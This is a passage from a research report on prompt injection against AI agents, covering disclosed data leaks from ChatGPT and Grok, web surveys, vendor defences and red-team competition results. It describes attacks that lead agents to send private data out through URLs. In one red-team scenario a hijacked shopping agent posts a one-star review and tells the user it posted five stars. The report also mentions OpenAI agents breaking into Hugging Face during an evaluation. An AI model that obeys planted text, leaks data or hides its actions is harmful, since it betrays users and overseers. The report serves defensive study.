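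Bugcrowd reproduced the main attack within four days. OpenAI fixed the flaw on December 16, 81 days after the first report, and Radware disclosed it publicly on January 8, 2026, according to SecurityBrief US. Later that month, OpenAI published a description of a broader safeguard for links. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, warned that such a safeguard protects only features whose developers know about it and adopt it.

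### The closest laboratory result

A month after Radware disclosed ShadowLeak, *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) described a similar experiment on an agent the researchers had built. The agent could read web pages and search a fictional company's internal documents, one of which contained a secret. The researchers asked it to summarise a blog post in which they had hidden instructions to look up the secret and send it to their server. They combined 89 attack texts with 12 forms of wording or disguise and tried each of the 1,068 combinations once on each model.

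Grok-4 leaked the secret in 72.4% of attempts, Qwen3-235B in 28.3% and Llama 4 Maverick in 10.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-nano never leaked it, and the other models from OpenAI, Google and Amazon did so in at most 1.4% of attempts. Larger models were not clearly safer. Rall and colleagues attribute OpenAI's good results to training models to prioritize developer and user instructions over text returned by a tool.

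ShadowLeak caused the same type of leak in an OpenAI product and worked at least half the time in both companies' tests, even though this study's results suggested that an OpenAI agent would almost never leak data in this way. One reason is that Rall and colleagues used fixed attack texts, several of them public since 2023, whereas Radware kept revising its email until it worked. Radware's first attempts failed, as the laboratory results would suggest. The study's results were therefore a fair guide to how OpenAI's product would handle a standard attack, but they underestimated what a persistent attacker could achieve.

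The models also differed. Rall and colleagues tested small OpenAI models such as GPT-5-nano, while OpenAI had built deep research on a version of o3.

Disguising the instructions had opposite effects in the two settings. In the laboratory, plain instructions worked best, and every rewording or encoding lowered the success rate because it made the instructions harder for the model to follow. But the laboratory agent had no defences beyond the model's own training. Rall and colleagues predicted that disguise would become essential once a system had further checks, and Radware found that it did. The best attack on an unprotected open agent may therefore work poorly against a product, and a product's resistance to that attack is weak evidence that the product is secure.

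Academic researchers had already foreseen the general weakness. In March 2025, *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* showed that a hostile web page or file could make an open agent system compile a profile of its user and send it to an attacker. The researchers could run this test only on CrewAI, because their other frameworks had no access to extra data sources. In June, the month of Radware's first report, *Mind the Web* described how instructions on a website led Browser Use, an open agent that had been asked to summarise a page, to send out a file from the user's computer.

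These studies predicted that an agent with private data, untrusted content and internet access could leak that data. They could not predict how OpenAI's address checks would behave, or that the order in which a chat used memory and Gmail would matter. Open agents such as STORM have neither memory nor Gmail access, and a researcher who connected a mailbox to one would be testing their own permissions and checks rather than OpenAI's.

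### Flaws outside the model

Later disclosures involved flaws that a test of the backbone model was even less likely to find. In March 2026 the security company Check Point described a hidden route for data to leave the sandbox, the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. According to Check Point Research, one malicious prompt could make any later message in a chat liable to leak, including ChatGPT's summaries of uploaded files or medical assessments. The user had to enter the prompt, perhaps after copying it from a website, but a malicious custom version of ChatGPT could exploit the same flaw. OpenAI had fixed the flaw on February 20, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously.

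In September 2026 Check Point disclosed a way to pass data between different users' ChatGPT accounts. Each user's code ran in a separate container, but all the containers fetched software through one internal service. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that a container could leave data on that service for another account's container to read. The attacker still had to persuade the victim to use a prepared prompt or open a shared conversation. In the demonstration, ChatGPT then fetched email from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session while answering the victim's question normally.

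OpenAI took the service out of use. The flaw was a broken separation between accounts. It was unrelated to how well the model resists instructions in web pages, although the attack also needed the model to obey the attacker's text. An open agent on one researcher's computer has no other customers, so testing it could not have revealed this flaw.

medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports Check Point's statement that the same internal service also played a part in the compromise of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found in its August investigation that OpenAI's own agents carried out that break-in during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. The break-in is evidence that the service was a real weak point, but not that criminals had used it to read anyone's email.

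Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes an attack that combined weaknesses in several parts of Grok, xAI's chatbot. A web page contained hidden instructions in a form that content filters could not read. Grok decoded them in its own code sandbox and then treated the result as trustworthy. If a user asked for a summary of the page, the attack could leak their chat history without the user clicking on anything. Adversa AI reported the flaw to xAI in June and could still reproduce the attack on August 19, the day before it published the disclosure, which omits the working details.

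On Google's Gemini, the user supplied the disguised request, so the same technique was instead a jailbreak and exposed nobody's private data. Adversa AI says the technique's success rate against Gemini fell sharply over the summer, though not to zero. The technique revealed a related weakness in both products, but the harm depended on what each product did after decoding the text.

AI browsers are more exposed because they act inside a user's logged-in accounts. Fortune (2025) reported that Brave, a rival browser maker, disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's Comet and warned that all AI browsers are vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. After OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a copied link could manipulate its agent. OpenAI responded that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to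 scams on the web.

Some flaws in browser agents do not involve injected text. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that Anthropic's Claude for Chrome did not check whether a click came from a person. Manifold Security had found that another browser extension could fake the click and start one of nine built-in tasks, including ones that read the user's email and calendar. The attacker first needed a hostile extension in the victim's browser. Training Claude to resist injections would not have fixed this flaw, and testing the same model in an open framework would not have found it.

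The table compares the five cases in which researchers got private data out of ChatGPT or Grok. All were demonstrations, and none has a publicly known victim.

| Product and date of disclosure | What the attacker needed | Faulty part | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT deep research, September 2025 | An email in a connected mailbox | Model and link handling | Fixed about seven weeks after the report |
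| ChatGPT with connected apps, January 2026 | An email or a shared file | Link handling and memory permissions | Fixed after 81 days |
| ChatGPT's code sandbox, March 2026 | A prompt the user enters, or a rigged custom version | Sandbox | Fixed before disclosure |
| Grok, August 2026 | A web page the user asks about | Model, filters and control of outgoing requests | Still open about two months after the report |
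| ChatGPT across accounts, September 2026 | A prompt or a shared conversation | Separation between sandboxes | Internal service removed |

OpenAI closed each of these routes in ChatGPT, but researchers kept finding others. In November 2026, they extracted chat data through a page-preview feature even with Lockdown Mode, a restrictive security setting, on, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). OpenAI has since patched that flaw.

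### How much weight disclosures can bear

A disclosure proves that a particular product had a flaw at a particular time, which no test on an open research agent can prove. It does not show what share of attacks would succeed, because researchers report the version of an attack that worked on an account they had prepared, after an unknown number of versions that failed. The 100% for ShadowLeak is therefore the success rate of the best email found after a search, whereas the 72.4% for Grok-4 in the laboratory is an average over good and bad attacks.

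Counting disclosures is no better for comparing products. Four of the five cases in the table concern ChatGPT, although OpenAI's models were among the most resistant in the laboratory test and Grok-4 was the weakest. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by Radware's count, so a flaw in it attracts more attention and researchers have more reason to look for one. It also has many connected features to examine. A product may have no disclosures because it is secure or because it has had little scrutiny.

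The firms that find these flaws also sell security products. Radware ended its account of ShadowLeak by recommending continuous monitoring of agents' actions and inviting readers to try its own product for protecting agents. Adversa AI sells a security platform for agents. Both firms therefore have a reason to choose alarming examples and memorable names. Still, Bugcrowd reproduced one of Radware's attacks, and OpenAI changed its product in response to both of Radware's reports, which is evidence that the flaws are real.

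Commercial interest matters more when a firm generalises beyond what it tested. Radware demonstrated ShadowLeak with Gmail but wrote that the same pattern would work with Google Drive, Outlook, GitHub and any other connected source. Check Point warned that other companies' assistants might have a flaw like the one between ChatGPT accounts. Both claims are plausible because the designs are similar, but they are predictions about transfer, like an academic's prediction that a finding on an open agent will apply to a product.

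Public disclosures also omit flaws that vendors fix quietly and flaws that attackers keep secret. The number of published flaws is therefore a minimum, but the success rates reported with them are probably higher than a typical attacker would achieve.

Press coverage can blur the difference between a demonstration and a real attack. Gulf News' *Users are urged to be careful about what they connect* distinguished them well by telling readers that Check Point's finding did not mean strangers were secretly reading every ChatGPT account.

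### Hidden instructions on the live web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for injection attempts made outside laboratories. The study searched the pages at 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injected instructions, then excluded matches in tutorials and news articles. This left 12,075 hidden or visible instructions on 9,676 pages. Two search services brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages.

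In the Common Crawl sample, about eight pages in a million contained such an instruction. If an agent opened 100 random pages for each report, it would encounter an instruction in roughly 1 of every 1,200 reports. Real agents do not choose pages at random. Instructions were rarer on the most popular sites, which search engines tend to favour, but an attacker can aim a page at a particular question.

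Most of the instructions were unrelated to stealing data. The table shows the purposes Khodayari and colleagues judged them to have, and one instruction could have several.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them output nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted content from AI | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
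| Replacing the AI's task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Nine of the 13 attempts at theft were requests for an AI system to reveal its developer's instructions, and only four were for other secrets. The promotional instructions are more relevant to research agents, because they are meant to change what an AI system recommends or cites. However, many of them came from a few websites. All 542 instructions requiring a citation came from two sites.

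Site owners had written most of the instructions. In Common Crawl, only 220 of the 12,075 (1.8%) came from visitors, for example in forum comments. This figure may understate how often people manipulate forums, because the search covered only explicit commands. It would have missed a fake review that praises a product, which is the type of planted text that worked on the open agents in the Cornell Tech study.

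Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions had any effect. They selected 100 different instructions, kept each in its surrounding page, and asked 13 models to summarize every page in four formats. The models followed the hidden instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The two commercial models did so in five of 800 runs (0.6%). Small open models did so most often, in 4.2% of runs.

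The format of the page mattered as much as the model. Across all models, attacks succeeded in 3.9% of runs when the researchers reduced the page to plain text and 1.1% when they kept its HTML, which can reveal that a passage was hidden from human readers. Part of that difference arose because some long pages exceeded a model's capacity and produced no usable summary. Stripping pages to plain text may still make a framework's backbone model more vulnerable to these attacks, and outsiders cannot see how a commercial product prepares the pages it reads.

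These rates give every distinct instruction equal weight, however many pages carried it, so they do not show how likely a model is to obey the instruction on a typical affected page. Obeying was also often harmless, as when a model switched to German. In six cases, a model pointed out the hidden instruction and followed it anyway. Summarising one page is much simpler than a research agent's work. The models also had no private data, so the test could not measure data theft.

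Attempts may be increasing. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis of Common Crawl that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. They also cite a report by the security firm Palo Alto Networks, which observed better-disguised injections in its own internet traffic data. Neither company estimated how common injections are across the whole web.

Such searches are most likely to miss skilled attacks. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their search could miss disguised or non-English instructions, and pages that show the hostile text only to AI agents. It also didn't cover private mailboxes. An email like the one in ShadowLeak would never appear in a public web archive, so the 13 attempts at theft are almost no evidence of how often attackers try to steal data by email.

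## What defences do vendors add, and what do they stop?

Companies that sell AI agents make the model harder to fool, by training it and screening what it reads, and limit the damage an attacker can do after fooling it. OpenAI explains these limits by comparing an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie convincingly, so the company's software caps the refunds whatever the worker believes.

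The two approaches also fail in different ways. Trained models and screening tools catch many attacks but miss some, which is why the Frontier Model Forum calls screening tools "probabilistic" controls. A deterministic control, such as a block on outgoing network traffic, applies whatever action the model attempts, and fails only where its designers left a gap.

### Training, reminders and screening

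Anthropic trains Claude on simulated web pages that contain injected instructions, and rewards it for recognising and refusing them even when they look authoritative or urgent. Google and OpenAI also train their models on attacks. OpenAI says most attempts it knows of to make ChatGPT leak secrets fail because the model refuses. This protection is part of the backbone model, so an open research agent gets much of it if it runs on a recent commercial model, but not if it runs on an older or less carefully trained one.

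A simpler measure is to remind the model of its task. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes surrounding the content Gemini reads with security instructions that tell it to do what the user asked and ignore any commands in that content. Developers of open agents can easily add such reminders, but the benefit depends on the model, as it did for the warnings Bi and colleagues tested.

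Vendors also screen content with classifiers, separate models that sort text into safe and unsafe. Google runs them on a user's emails and files. Gemini leaves out any items they flag as containing malicious instructions and answers from the rest, or gives no answer if they flag every item. Anthropic scans all untrusted content that reaches Claude. According to Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, Microsoft's Copilot apparently had classifiers for injections too, but the EchoLeak attack got past them in 2025.

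A classifier can also check the agent's actions before it takes them. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes one that compares each planned action, such as opening a new website, with the user's original request and blocks actions that don't match. This can catch an attack after it has misled the model.

OpenAI says that tools that screen incoming text usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, and the tools often lack the context to do so.

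### Attack-and-patch cycles

Vendors repeat this work as new attacks appear. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to fool the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. The attacker drafts an injection, tests it against the agent in a simulator, and revises it before settling on a final version. It can read the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders. When the attacker finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and looks for ways to improve the surrounding safeguards.

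The attacker found one attack in which a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI says the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

Google has a similar cycle for Gemini in Gmail, Docs and its other Workspace apps. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes a catalogue of attacks from Google's testers, automated tools, outside researchers and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, generate variants and retrain the defences on them. Because retraining takes time, they can first block a specific attack with a configuration change. They then simulate attacks with and without the defence to measure its effect. Gavish reports that training has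 lowered the success rate of attacks on Gemini but gives no figures.

Google looks for newly published attacks and checks whether they work on its products. An open agent gets no such checks unless its developers or users run them. An attack from a paper may therefore soon stop working on Gemini while still working on the copy of the open agent that the researchers tested.

### Limits on links and actions

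The ShadowLeak attack got data out of ChatGPT by putting it in a URL that the agent then opened. OpenAI now lets its agents open a URL automatically only if an independent web index already contains that exact URL. The crawler that builds the index has no access to users' chats, so a URL containing an employee's name and home address is very unlikely to be in it. If the URL is missing, ChatGPT either tries another site or warns the user before opening the URL.

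OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites but found it inadequate, because a link to a trusted site can redirect to an untrusted one, and people who see frequent false alarms learn to click through warnings. Its broader safeguard, Safe Url, checks whether information from a conversation is about to reach a third party, and if so blocks the transfer or asks the user to approve it. OpenAI applies Safe Url to searches and page visits in deep research.

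Anthropic has a related rule for the web-fetching tool it offers developers. Claude can open addresses that the user supplied or that earlier searches and pages returned, but it can't construct new ones. The rule is part of the tool, so an open agent that uses Claude but fetches pages with its own code doesn't get the protection. Anthropic warns in its documentation that some risk remains. Willison (2026) reported in July that the researcher Ayush Paul had found a flaw in the design.

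Google removes suspicious links from Gemini's answers and blocks images from outside addresses, which closes the route that EchoLeak used. However, *Gemini Browsing Tool*, by the security firm Tenable, reports that these measures did not cover the tool Gemini uses to browse the web, which could still leak a user's saved information and location. Google fixed the flaw after Tenable reported it in April 2025.

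Vendors don't always agree on which leaks they need to close. The security firm Checkmarx says Microsoft did not commit to fixing a leak in Copilot Chat that required no click from the user, because Microsoft did not consider it a vulnerability. In 2023, the blog Embrace The Red reported an automatic leak to Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft blocked it in Bing Chat that May, but OpenAI showed little interest in fixing it in ChatGPT.

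Vendors also limit agents by having them ask the user to confirm some actions. Gemini may ask before deleting a calendar event, and OpenAI's agents ask before completing a purchase or sending an email. Atlas has a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's accounts. It also has a "Watch Mode", which Fortune (2025) describes as keeping users aware of what the agent does on sensitive sites. Such measures do less for a research agent because it mostly reads.

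### Why a slanted report gets through

The table compares these safeguards against two attacks. Its last column refers to agents such as STORM and gpt-researcher in the form researchers usually test.

| Safeguard | Main purpose | Against an injection that steals data | Against a slanted page with no instructions | In open research agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training against injections | Make the model harder to fool | Often works | Little help | Depends on the backbone model |
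| Reminders | Make the model harder to fool | Sometimes works | Depends on the model | Easy to add |
| Screening for instructions | Make the model harder to fool | Catches simpler attacks | Little help | Usually absent |
| Link checks | Limit damage | Block the routes they cover | No help | Usually absent |
| User confirmation | Limit damage | Works if the user notices | No help | Usually absent for individual actions |
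| Restricted modes | Limit damage | Close many routes | Little help | Absent, but the owner can cut network access |
| Attack-and-patch cycles | Improve the other safeguards | Help with attacks the vendor finds | Little help if they target only injections | Absent |

Even when all these safeguards work as designed, a research agent can still recommend a nonexistent dishwasher because someone praised it in a Reddit comment. The thread's address is public, so it passes the link check, and the classifier finds no hidden instructions. No private data leaves the product, and the agent buys nothing, so the user has nothing to confirm.

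OpenAI analyses attacks in terms of a "source" (a way to influence the system) and a "sink" (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). For data theft, the sink is an outgoing request, which a vendor can block. But when an attack slants a report, the sink is the report itself, and the vendor can't block that without taking away the product. OpenAI acknowledges that its link checks don't guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of misleading content.

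Better source selection and cross-checking could help, though Luo and colleagues found in their sandbox that they have drawbacks. Commercial safeguards are therefore a good reason to doubt that the rate of data theft measured on an open agent applies to a product, but a much weaker reason to dismiss a finding about slanted reports.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is OpenAI's strictest attempt to limit damage. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. The setting is optional, and OpenAI says most people don't need it.

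In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT browses only saved copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. ChatGPT also can't download files or use Agent Mode, and code written in its Canvas editor can't reach the internet. Deep research is disabled. OpenAI says it disables features when it can't give strong deterministic guarantees that data will be safe. The mode therefore protects users by removing the research agent, and anyone who wants a deep-research report has to turn Lockdown Mode off for that chat.

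OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists features that the setting doesn't change, including memory, file uploads and conversation sharing. In administrator-managed workplace accounts, the setting doesn't automatically disable every connected app. The page also says that an instruction hidden in a saved web page or an uploaded file could still make an answer wrong.

Willison (2026) praised the design because it uses fixed rules to block the route by which data could leave, rather than relying on an AI system that an attacker might also fool to judge each request. But he said the mode's existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief. OpenAI describes the mode as an addition to its other protections, though it says some network features carry risks that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address.

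On November 5, 2026, The Hacker News reported that Check Point had found a way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which restricts outside connections. ChatGPT's web page preview could open content that escaped those restrictions. An attack could start from a malicious prompt, a custom version of ChatGPT or a shared chat. In the desktop app, the attacker could steal chat data without the victim clicking anything. The attacker could also show a fake update message to trick the victim into installing malware.

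OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18, about seven weeks before Check Point disclosed it. It made the change on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. A week before the disclosure, another firm, Parameter Labs, described a different flaw in the same preview feature. That flaw could let an attacker take over a user's account.

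The bypass worked because OpenAI had restricted browsing but left another feature able to send data out, as it had with earlier leaks from ChatGPT. It did not depend on getting the model to treat a bad request as acceptable. This kind of gap is easier to fix than a model's tendency to treat what it reads as true, because closing the gap blocks that route for every user. But a fixed rule covers only the routes its designers listed, and each new feature may add another.

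### How published defences fared against adaptive attacks

Developers of defences aimed at the model often test them on a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker can keep changing an attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

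The researchers used four kinds of attacker. The first used a model's internal calculations to work out which changes to the text would help. The second was a language model that learned from the scores its attempts received. The third repeatedly altered its most promising attempts and kept the best. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online competition. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to succeed.

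| Type of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
| Changes to the prompt | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% for both |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Screening | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for all three |
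| Screening | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden tests for injections | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |
| Hidden tests for injections | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often, as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. People were the strongest attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in every one.

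The attackers could make many attempts and learn from each. Nasr and colleagues also gave them plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could withstand a strong attacker, not how much effort breaking it would take. These figures therefore don't mean that a planted page would fool a protected agent more than 90% of the time. The tests also differed between defences, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove that it is the best of the screening tools.

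### Does that result apply to layered products?

Nasr and colleagues mostly studied research versions of defences, one at a time. A commercial product combines several, so an attack that defeats one may fail against another. The researchers' automated search for attacks also received the screening tools' confidence scores, which a product wouldn't normally show to users. Someone attacking a live product has less information, and the vendor may notice repeated attempts.

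But there are good reasons to take the result seriously. Model Armor is a commercial Google product, and the attack got past it when the underlying model was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, much as Google's reminders point Gemini back to its task. Nasr and colleagues also say that their attacks still worked against several screening tools combined, but they give little detail about those tests.

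Google found the same pattern when its researchers adapted their attacks to the defences they were testing on Gemini 2.0. The success rate rose in 16 of 24 cases, according to SecurityWeek. Attackers can also get some feedback from a real product by testing attacks on their own accounts, as Radware did with ShadowLeak. Google tells users when it has blocked an injection, which helps honest users but also lets an attacker know that an attempt failed.

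OpenAI's attack-and-patch cycle may work better than the three training defences in the study, which relied on attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues note that, in earlier work on image recognition, training gave meaningful protection only when the system faced new attacks optimised against it as it learned. Even then, it protected only against the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI's automated attacker brings its training closer to that method, but the competition results suggest that people will still find attacks that an automated attacker misses.

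The study also leaves out defences that limit what a fooled agent can reach. All 12 that it covers try to stop the model from being fooled or to detect an attack. The results therefore don't directly bear on link checks or Lockdown Mode, and how well those work depends on gaps like the one in the preview feature. A research design called CaMeL also limits what a fooled agent can reach. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it turns the user's request into restricted code and tracks where each piece of data came from, so text on a web page can't silently become a command. A false claim in that text could still end up in a report.

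Given the findings of Nasr and colleagues, it is safest to assume that a persistent attacker will sometimes get past a product's training and screening. Whether private data then leaves the system depends on the product's limits on outgoing requests.

### What vendors say about the remaining risk

The vendors don't promise complete protection. In December 2025, OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and said it expected to work on the problem for years. Gavish writes that prompt injection is not a technical problem that "you 'solve' and move on". Anthropic said in November 2025 that even a 1% success rate for attacks was a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune.

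Anthropic's results have improved since then. It reports that no attack succeeded against its newer models in an evaluation it first developed for the Claude in Chrome pilot, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covered similar results for one of them. Nasr and colleagues would not treat such a score as proof that nobody can break the defence. On its help page for the Chrome extension, Anthropic still calls prompt injection the biggest risk for AI tools that use a browser, and says that using the extension carries "inherent risks" despite its classifiers.

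OpenAI now puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some features that connect to the internet. It says it will remove the label once its safeguards have reduced a feature's risk enough for general use, but it has not published a success rate or other threshold for that decision.

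## How often do attacks succeed in red-team tests of commercial models?

Vendors rarely publish success rates for attacks on their finished products. Much more is public about the models inside those products, mostly from red-team tests, in which people or programs attack a system with permission and count their successes. In these tests, a commercial model usually has simulated tools, such as an email account or a code repository, and the attackers try to make it misuse them. None of the tests described here covered a deep-research mode.

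The security company Gray Swan has run the largest public competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one it held with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a late 2025 competition that covered only indirect prompt injection. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran smaller experiments on what it calls agent hijacking, a type of indirect prompt injection, and reported them in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025.

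| Test | Models | Scenarios | Attempts | What counted as success | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | 22 | 44 | 1.8 million | The agent broke its operator's rules | 1.47% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning) | 6.49% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 13 | 41 | About 272,000 | The agent took a harmful action and, in most scenarios, hid it from the user | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
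| CAISI | 1 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Tasks in four simulated settings | Not stated | The agent completed the attacker's task | 11% (best known attack) | 81% (best new attack) |

The competition rates look far lower than CAISI's partly because Gray Swan divided successes by all attempts, including beginners' first tries, while CAISI reported the rate for its strongest attack.

### How the tests worked

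In the spring 2025 competition, nearly 2,000 people attacked agents without knowing which model ran each one. Every agent had simulated tools and a set of rules. One was a medical clerk with access to patients' records, and attackers won if they got it to break its rule against revealing another patient's records. Automated judges scored the attempts, and government experts ruled on appeals. Competitors made every model fail in every scenario at least once. On the leaderboard published by Gray Swan (2025), GPT-4o had the lowest attack success rate of the named models from outside Anthropic, at 2.41%.

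Competitors could attack an agent directly, by talking to it, or indirectly, by planting text in something it read. Only indirect attacks resemble an outsider's attack on a research agent, and they succeeded much more often than direct ones (27.1% compared with 5.7%). However, Zou and colleagues can't have calculated these averages over all attempts, because their combined figure is 12.7%, while 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only 3.4%. The gap between the two rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

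In the late 2025 competition, each scenario began partway through a task, after the user had made a request and the agent had fetched an email, file or web page. The competitor wrote part of that content. In one scenario, a shopping assistant read customer reviews before posting a review for its user. A planted comment made it post a one-star review instead of the five-star review the user had asked for, and the assistant told the user that it had posted five stars.

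Counting an attack as successful only if the agent also hid what it had done lowered the rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but met the other conditions in only about half of those, which gives the headline rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, compared with a headline rate of 0.5%. The higher figures are more relevant to data theft, because a password sent to an attacker is exposed even if the agent admits sending it.

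Other conditions helped the attackers. They could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, and Gray Swan asked vendors to switch off any filters that normally run with their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, and they did not test multi-turn attacks.

CAISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. Known attacks hijacked the model at most 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK institute then used some of the office tasks to write new attacks for that model, and tried them on office tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings. The model is now old, but the large increase suggests that tests using only known attacks can greatly understate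 how often an attacker could succeed.

### Do attacks that beat one model beat another?

In his talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou, who led the analysis of the spring 2025 competition, estimated that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer between models. His team found that attacks on the more robust models transferred best, and that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

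Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the late 2025 competition on all 13 models that took part and two that had not. The table shows how often attacks that had succeeded against one model worked on others.

| Model the attacks had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 10% | 12–69% |
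| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | More than 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Attacks that had succeeded against a model often failed when repeated on the same model. As a result, attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on many other models about as reliably as they did when repeated on Claude. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen, an open-weight model, almost never worked on the strongest Claude models. Gray Swan relied on this when it published 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model.

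Dziemian and colleagues suggest that to get past strong safety training, an attack has to exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions, one that many models share. Their results fit that explanation, but they also fit at least two others. Competitors beat Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and those may have been the easiest scenarios on any model. The people who beat Claude may also have been the best attackers. The 50 most active competitors produced about 88% of the successful attacks, and some of them may have refined an idea on several models before it worked on Claude. The Claude figures also come from only 44 attacks, so the 44% at the bottom of the range represents about 19 successes.

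Open research agents often run on small or old models, so an injection that succeeds against one of them is weak evidence about a product built on a much more robust model. If an injection succeeds against the robust model, it will probably work on the open agent's model too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reaches the same conclusion about the direction of transfer.

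Attackers can also reuse some attacks across tasks and models with little adjustment. In the late 2025 competition, near-identical versions of one template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. In the spring competition, competitors could reuse another template by changing only the harmful task, and it worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. However, a vendor that trains its model on a popular template may block many copies at once.

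These results apply to planted instructions. They don't show that findings about false product claims transfer in the same way, and model rankings reversed between two studies of such claims.

### Are more capable models harder to fool?

More capable models were not reliably safer. In the late 2025 competition, models with higher scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, tended to have slightly lower attack success rates. But the correlation was weak (r = −0.31) and, with so few models, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

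The developer mattered more. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the attack rate fell from 1.3% for Haiku, the smallest model, to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. A newer model from the same company may also be much more resistant to attack. The rerun attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that difference may arise because competitors had designed some of the attacks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and none for Gemini 3 Pro.

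Larger models were not always more resistant to attack. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but in spring 2025 attacks on it succeeded slightly more often (2.58% against 2.41%).

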